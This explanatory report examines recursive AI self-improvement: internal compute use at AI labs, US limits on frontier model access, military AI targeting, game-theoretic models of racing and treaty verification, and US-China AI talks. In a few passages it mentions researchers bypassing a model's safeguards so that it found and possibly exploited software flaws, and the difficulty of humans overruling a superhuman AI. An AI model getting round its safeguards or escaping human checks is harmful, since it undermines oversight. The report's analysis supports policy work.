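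Epoch AI compared OpenAI with the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which spend about a tenth as much on compute, and found that all three use only a small part of their research compute for final training runs. But a company behind the frontier should be able to skip many compute-intensive experiments, because the leader has already shown which ideas work. Moving compute from research to deployment would therefore slow a follower less than it would slow the leader.

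### The hundredfold shift inside OpenAI

Companies now run their finished models on a large scale for their own researchers, so running a model no longer usually means deploying it to customers, as it once did. In the six months to July 2026, the share of OpenAI's research compute that went to internal coding models grew 100-fold. Agents' use of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) within the company grew only about 22-fold, according to The Decoder. Either each token now takes far more computing, perhaps because the newer models are larger, or the two figures cover different kinds of work.

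A share can't exceed 100%, so one that grew 100-fold started at 1% at most, and probably much less. If it started at 0.1%, it would have reached 10% by July.

Cunningham and colleagues provide a way to judge whether a share of that size could make the loop sustain itself. In one version of their model, the response of research effort to a better AI equals the share of research spending that goes to inference multiplied by γ, which measures how much an improvement in the AI's quality is worth compared with running more copies. Older studies imply that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Even with γ at 0.3, inference would need about half the research budget to reach the earlier threshold of about 0.15 per point of capability. With γ at 0.15, no share would be large enough.

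A 10% share gives a response of at most 0.03, well below the 0.09 that the same authors derived from productivity surveys. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimates of γ are out of date and combine studies of different tasks, so today's agents may be worth much more than the formula implies. Staff may also have overestimated how much the models help them. Still, it is fairly clear that each improvement in the model does more for a company's research as the company spends a larger share of its research budget on running AI.

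The same chip running the same model can serve either development or deployment, which makes development hard for governments to regulate. A rule that limited training runs would not cover development done by running existing models. To limit that, a regulator would need to know who was using the models and for what.

### Mythos Preview and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its model Mythos Preview to the public, because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. Instead, Anthropic deployed it for cyber defence in Project Glasswing. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, calls the model the most powerful cyber weapon in history, but that claim is hard to verify.

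Anthropic's own staff also used the model. Whatever the company's motives, holding the model back gave defenders an early start, left rivals with nothing to distill, and gave Anthropic's researchers a better tool than anyone outside could buy. A company that held back a model purely to get ahead would act in much the same way, so other countries can't easily tell caution from hoarding, and a nervous government may assume it is hoarding.

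Two months later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for every customer, days after their launch. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate.

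Anthropic traced the government's concern to a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, allowing the model to discover software flaws and possibly exploit them. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reports that Fable 5 became widely available again, while Mythos 5 went only to selected American organisations with federal approval.

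In the same week, OpenAI limited access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request. Only about 20 approved organisations could use it at first, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI accepted the limit as a temporary step but objected to making it the norm, because it "keeps the best tools from users", including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI fully launched the model in July.

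Both episodes were short, and the main reason for them seems to have been cybersecurity rather than competition with China. But they show that the US government can stop the deployment of a frontier model within days. The intervention was also imprecise, because an order about foreigners cut off Americans too. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, so it could have slowed development as well.

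President Trump had also signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Vetting delays deployment but lets the company keep using the model in its own research, whereas the 14-day wait that Anthropic later adopted for using new models in capabilities research delays the research itself. If effective compute triples every year, a 30-day delay means the company's internal model has about 9% more effective compute than the public one. If it grows 81-fold a year, the gap is about 44%. A government worried about secret acceleration should therefore be careful about relying on release checks alone.

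### Early or late on the battlefield

The choice is harder for armed forces, because a war may begin before the better system is ready and an unreliable one can kill the wrong people. Daniels and Chang were early critics of the view that the side to use AI "the most and soonest wins", objecting in a 2021 paper that it ignores the new weaknesses, costs and accidents that come with adoption. They also expected AI to change what makes a country powerful, so an army that used it only to improve its existing methods could miss the larger opportunity.

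Daniels and Chang worried about reliability, partly because engineers often couldn't explain why a deep learning system behaved as it did. They cited Michael Jordan, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who compared building large AI systems to building bridges before civil engineering existed. Enemies could make a system less reliable by corrupting its training data or showing it images designed to confuse it. Automated systems can also react to false information faster than people can correct it. In 2013, American trading algorithms reacted to a false report that hackers had posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account. Daniels and Chang therefore wanted the military to make special investments in testing.

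Models have improved enormously since then, so the paper is weak evidence about how reliable they are now. Its advice about testing is less out of date. Daniels and Chang didn't conclude that armies should simply wait. They expected AI to spread as information technology did in the 1990s, when people adopted it despite its security problems because it was so useful.

How much a country loses by waiting to deploy a new system depends mostly on how likely a war is. Suppose the system would be worth 100 units of advantage in a war, and the chance of war in the coming year is 5%. A country that tests for another year then gives up five units on average, so the delay is worthwhile if it prevents accidents, in peacetime or war, that would do more than five units of harm. If the country is already at war, it gives up all 100 units by waiting, and only very serious flaws would justify the delay.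 In wartime, when mistakes are most likely to kill people, an army will therefore tend to field systems that it would have kept testing in peacetime.

A military can deploy AI at different times for different uses. A program that predicts when a truck needs repairs can be wrong fairly often without much harm, but a mistake in choosing targets may be irreversible. Using AI early in maintenance and logistics would also give the military experience with its data and suppliers before it had to rely on AI in combat.

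The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a test of this kind of use. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

The causes of the strike are disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings, and overreliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei said a human makes the final decision, and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon hadn't published its findings by late November, so outsiders can't say with confidence how much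 the AI was to blame.

The pace is a problem in any case. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If a proper check of each target took half an hour, checking them all would take 500 hours, or more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts. An army that selects targets faster without adding people to check them has less time for each decision, even if a human formally makes every one.

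If outdated intelligence was the main cause, a better model might have made the same mistake from the same data. Absorption, which takes d years, includes keeping the data current, training officers to question the system and having enough people to check its output. A military would still have to do this work if it waited for a more capable AI.

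## Whether rivals can hold back together

A government that wants to slow down self-improving AI has to consider what its rival will do in the meantime, just as an army that wants to test a new system for another year has to consider what its enemy will field. The government's restraint achieves much less if its rival carries on. The rival's choice depends on what it could gain by cheating and whether anyone would notice.

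### Conitzer's game

In October 2026 Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory, attended a meeting on RSI organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Some people there called the race a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. Others, including Geoffrey Irving, disagreed. Conitzer tested the claim with a small game in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026).

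Two players each decide whether to start RSI. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it and 0 to the other. Each RSI process also causes expected damage r to each player. If r is 3/4, for example, the expected damage to each player from one process is three quarters of what its owner gains.

Suppose the damages add up, so two processes do twice as much harm as one. A player who starts gains 1 and suffers an extra r, whatever the other player does, so each player does better by starting if r is below 1. But if both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is less than the 0 each gets if neither starts when r is above 1/2. So the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only for r between 1/2 and 1. Both players gain even when both start if r is below 1/2, and neither wants to start if r is above 1. The table shows the results for r = 3/4, with A's result first.

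| r = 3/4, damages add up | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| A holds back | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Now suppose that RSI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger. Once B has started, A suffers r whether or not it starts too, so it is better off starting and getting the benefit. If r is below 1, both start and both gain, so there is no Prisoner's Dilemma. If r is above 1, the result depends on whether each expects the other to start.

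| r = 3/2, damages don't add up | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| A holds back | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

In this game, both players holding back is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing course alone. Both starting is also an equilibrium, but it leaves both worse off than if they had held back. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt.

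Conitzer compares rivals pursuing recursive self-improvement (RSI) to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but neither would light one if living there alone. If one neighbour's candles are already burning, though, the other is no safer sitting in the dark. Conitzer suspects that people get into this position by habit. The neighbours always used small, harmless candles, until one day only large ones were on sale. Similarly, people are so used to AI companies pushing ahead that they expect the companies to do the same with RSI.

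Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. The middle row below shows a case where the second process does half as much extra damage as the first.

| Extra damage from the second process | Both gain by starting | Prisoner's Dilemma | Two equilibria | Neither wants to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the first | r below 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | never | r above 1 |
| Half as much | r below 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | 1 to 2 | r above 2 |
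| None | r below 1 | never | r above 1 | never |

The game leaves out much of what makes great powers rivals. Conitzer gives the other side's RSI a value of 0, apart from the shared damage, and notes that a negative value wouldn't change the argument. Each player's better choice would stay the same, but mutual racing would be worse. If a rival's gain exactly cancels one's own, only the damage remains when both start, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for every r between 0 and 1, whether or not the damages add together. So governments that see AI as a contest for supremacy have more reason to want an agreement, even if they think the technology is fairly safe. A government that is confident of winning won't be persuaded by this.

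### What the numbers mean for diplomacy

When r = 3/4 and damages add up, a promise to hold back does very little by itself, because each side gains 1/4 by breaking it, whatever the other does. To deter cheating, an agreement needs an expected penalty greater than 1/4. If inspectors catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 1/2, or half of what a country hopes to gain from RSI. Very few international agreements carry penalties that large.

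Inspectors also have to detect cheating quickly. Suppose effective compute triples each year for countries that keep the agreement, but grows 81-fold a year for a country that secretly runs the self-improvement loop. The cheating country would be ahead by a factor of 1.3 after one month and 5 after six months.

When r = 3/2 and damages are not cumulative, diplomats need to build confidence more than fear of punishment. A player who starts gets −1/2 whatever the rival does. A player who holds back gets 0 if the rival also holds back and −3/2 if not, so holding back is better if the chance that the rival does the same is above two thirds. In general, that chance must be above 1/r, so greater danger makes agreement easier. If r were 10, any chance above 10% would be enough. Partial inspections and visible gestures, which would hardly help in a Prisoner's Dilemma, might be enough here.

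Holding back together gets harder with more players. Conitzer names four newer companies in the field (Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop) besides the large ones. If a player has ten potential rivals and each independently has a 95% chance of holding back, the chance that all of them do is only about 60%. A deal between two governments works much better if each can control its own companies.

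When r = 3/2 and damages add up, no treaty is needed, because starting hurts the country that does it. A government only has to be convinced of the danger.

All of this assumes the two sides agree on r. If one government puts r at 3/4 and the other at 3/2, and damages don't add together, the first, more optimistic government will start regardless, and the second will then start as well. Persuading the more optimistic government could therefore matter more than any inspection system, and it may be just as difficult.

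Conitzer's working group at the meeting had to list conditions under which RSI would be acceptable. The conditions ranged from fixing weaknesses in computer systems, to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI, to making sure that AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks some members imagined a stronger version of today's AI, others AI that acts independently in the physical world, and others AI whose thinking people couldn't follow at all. Two governments that distrust each other would start with less agreement than this group, whose members were already worried about RSI and had volunteered to discuss it.

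### How information and a lead change the race

Conitzer's players are evenly matched and can only start or hold back. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, teams differ in capability and choose their own safety levels. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding disaster.

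Suppose two teams each consider a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, and both know how capable the other is. The leader can then only match its safety level to its lead, because the follower could overtake a more careful leader by taking more risk. A lead of 0.3 gives a 30% chance of avoiding disaster, and a lead of 0.6 gives 60%. The leader could also reach 60% with a lead of 0.3 if the teams were less hostile, with each considering a rival's safe victory half as good as its own. This is some support for the claim that a longer lead increases safety, but it also suggests that better relations could have the same effect.

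Surprisingly, more information can make disaster more likely. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance of avoiding disaster falls to a third. Teams that know they are close cut their safety levels sharply, and this outweighs the extra care a team takes when it knows it is far ahead.

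In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, information makes restraint easier, because a country that knows whether its rival has started racing can judge whether it needs to race at all. In the other model, the information is about how good the rival's AI is, which a country can use to judge how much risk it has to take to win. Inspectors should ideally confirm that each side is keeping the agreement without revealing how good its AI is.

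*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses a different argument to reach a model similar to Conitzer's Stag Hunt. They start from the racers' own assumption that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If so, a country about to lose the race has a reason to attack, and the country about to win may lose control of what it builds. Katzke and Futerman conclude that rational states should prefer mutual restraint and would race only because they don't trust each other, which they call a trust dilemma. Their argument is weakest for a country that expects a long lead and thinks it can control its AI, because that country may prefer winning to mutual restraint.

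### What an agreement would have to check

An agreement would first have to define what it forbids. Conitzer, as an ordinary user, got an AI model to train a language model from scratch with a single prompt, and it then tried out improvements when asked. The result wasn't very good, but anyone with a subscription can start a tiny, harmless version of recursive self-improvement this way, so a ban would need to set a minimum scale.

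It would also have to settle whether a process counts as RSI if people approve each step. Conitzer doubts that approval would mean much, and compares it to bail hearings, where judges tend to go along when an AI labels a defendant "high-risk", even though they know the work well. People would find it even harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouched for a more capable one.

Chips are the easiest thing to check. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and large data centres show up in satellite images. But the smuggling cases and the rented foreign data centres suggest that no government has a complete list of who is using which chips. Inspectors would need that list to rule out a secret cluster.

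Large training runs are harder to monitor, since a building's power use doesn't show what its chips are computing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The company would keep a full record of each run, and inspectors could check whether snapshots from a random sample of chips matched it. If a country has a million chips on the list and uses 10,000 of them for a secret run, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those 10,000, but sampling can't catch a run that uses only unlisted chips.

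A company's internal use of AI for research is the hardest of the three to observe, because from outside it looks the same as serving customers. Companies would be reluctant to show a foreign inspector their customers' data or their own research plans. A rule limiting research to, say, 5% of a company's compute would therefore be very hard to check.

Verification technology was still at an early stage in 2026. In August IFP recommended that the US government's AI testing body lead a consortium with industry to build prototypes. The consortium would also set up hardware to test them, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wanted research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and at the National Science Foundation. Separately, it proposed that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign compute without permission.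 These could be ready sooner, but a government accusing a rival of cheating would find it difficult to show evidence from spying to the rival or to allies.

### Why software is the hardest part

Inspectors can count chips, but a better algorithm may be a few pages of code. A researcher can keep it on a laptop or memorize it, and satellites won't detect it. If an agreement breaks down, both countries keep whatever they learned while it was in force.

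Better software also weakens limits on hardware. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above a certain size, and the smallest forbidden run takes 10,000 chips. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, about 370 chips can do the same work after three years. Inspectors would then have to sample about 8,000 chips instead of 300 for the same chance of catching the run. If the self-improvement loop made progress four times as fast, the same efficiency gain would take nine months.

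The two governments could lower the limit every year, but they would have to know how fast algorithms were improving in both countries. A country with a better method would have a strong reason to hide it. They could instead start with a limit far lower than needed, which would be safer but would stop a lot of harmless work.

Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining didn't stop research on algorithms, and a ban on large training runs wouldn't either. A serious agreement would therefore have to limit experiments as well.

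A verified limit on chips would also slow software progress if that progress requires experiments close to the size of the best models, as in the second of Whitfill and Wu's estimates. But if millions of automated researchers can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder and running small tests, a hidden cluster might be enough to get around the limit. This uncertainty makes it hard both to predict an intelligence explosion and to design a treaty to prevent one.

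### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held an early round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the talks focused on military uses, and the delegations were mismatched because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Little further cooperation followed until May 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, as a Chinese spokesman confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*.

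Xi then made a state visit to Washington in September. Beforehand, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) is the official American record of the visit, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes its AI passage next to the Chinese State Council's version. In both, the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and agree to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November in the American text and in November in the Chinese one.

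In the American text, this is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, not for AI that far surpasses people. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. Trump separately said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American AI companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*.

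The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the *Qiushi* article on the dangers of an intelligence explosion. According to Xinhua's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Trump opposed global regulation of AI the same day, warning that it could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

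Trump talked about guardrails for AI after the May meeting. On 20 November he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to develop joint guardrails, according to the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower agreement, saying the two leaders had agreed that a person must be involved whenever either country launches a major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua's account doesn't mention joint guardrails, a military agreement, or whether the November round of the dialogue took place.

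| Subject | American side | Chinese side |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI | Confirmed in writing | Confirmed in writing |
| Channel for AI incidents | Confirmed in writing | Confirmed in writing |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Only Xi's general call for human control |
| Joint guardrails | Agreed to develop them, according to Trump | Not in Xinhua's account |
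| Limits on training runs, chips or AI research by AI | None announced | None announced |

The military understanding, if both sides accept it, is fairly weak. A week later, neither government had explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of major operations, a much narrower commitment. Even the stricter version may not have changed much in the Iran war, where Amodei says a human already made each final decision.

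The incident channel could be more useful. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a government might mistake a failed training run for sabotage, so a quick way to ask the other side is valuable even between enemies. The dialogue could also bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together. But neither lets a government find out whether its rival has started RSI, so they provide little of the confidence that restraint would need in Conitzer's game.

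The two governments also haven't decided how safety relates to their competition over chips. Brookings lists export controls, open models and China's access to American models among the questions the dialogue would have to address. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in foreign data centres. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had nothing to do with competition, and that keeping America's lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That position is compatible with rules on how armies use AI, but hardly with an agreement to develop AI more slowly. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce still to settle.
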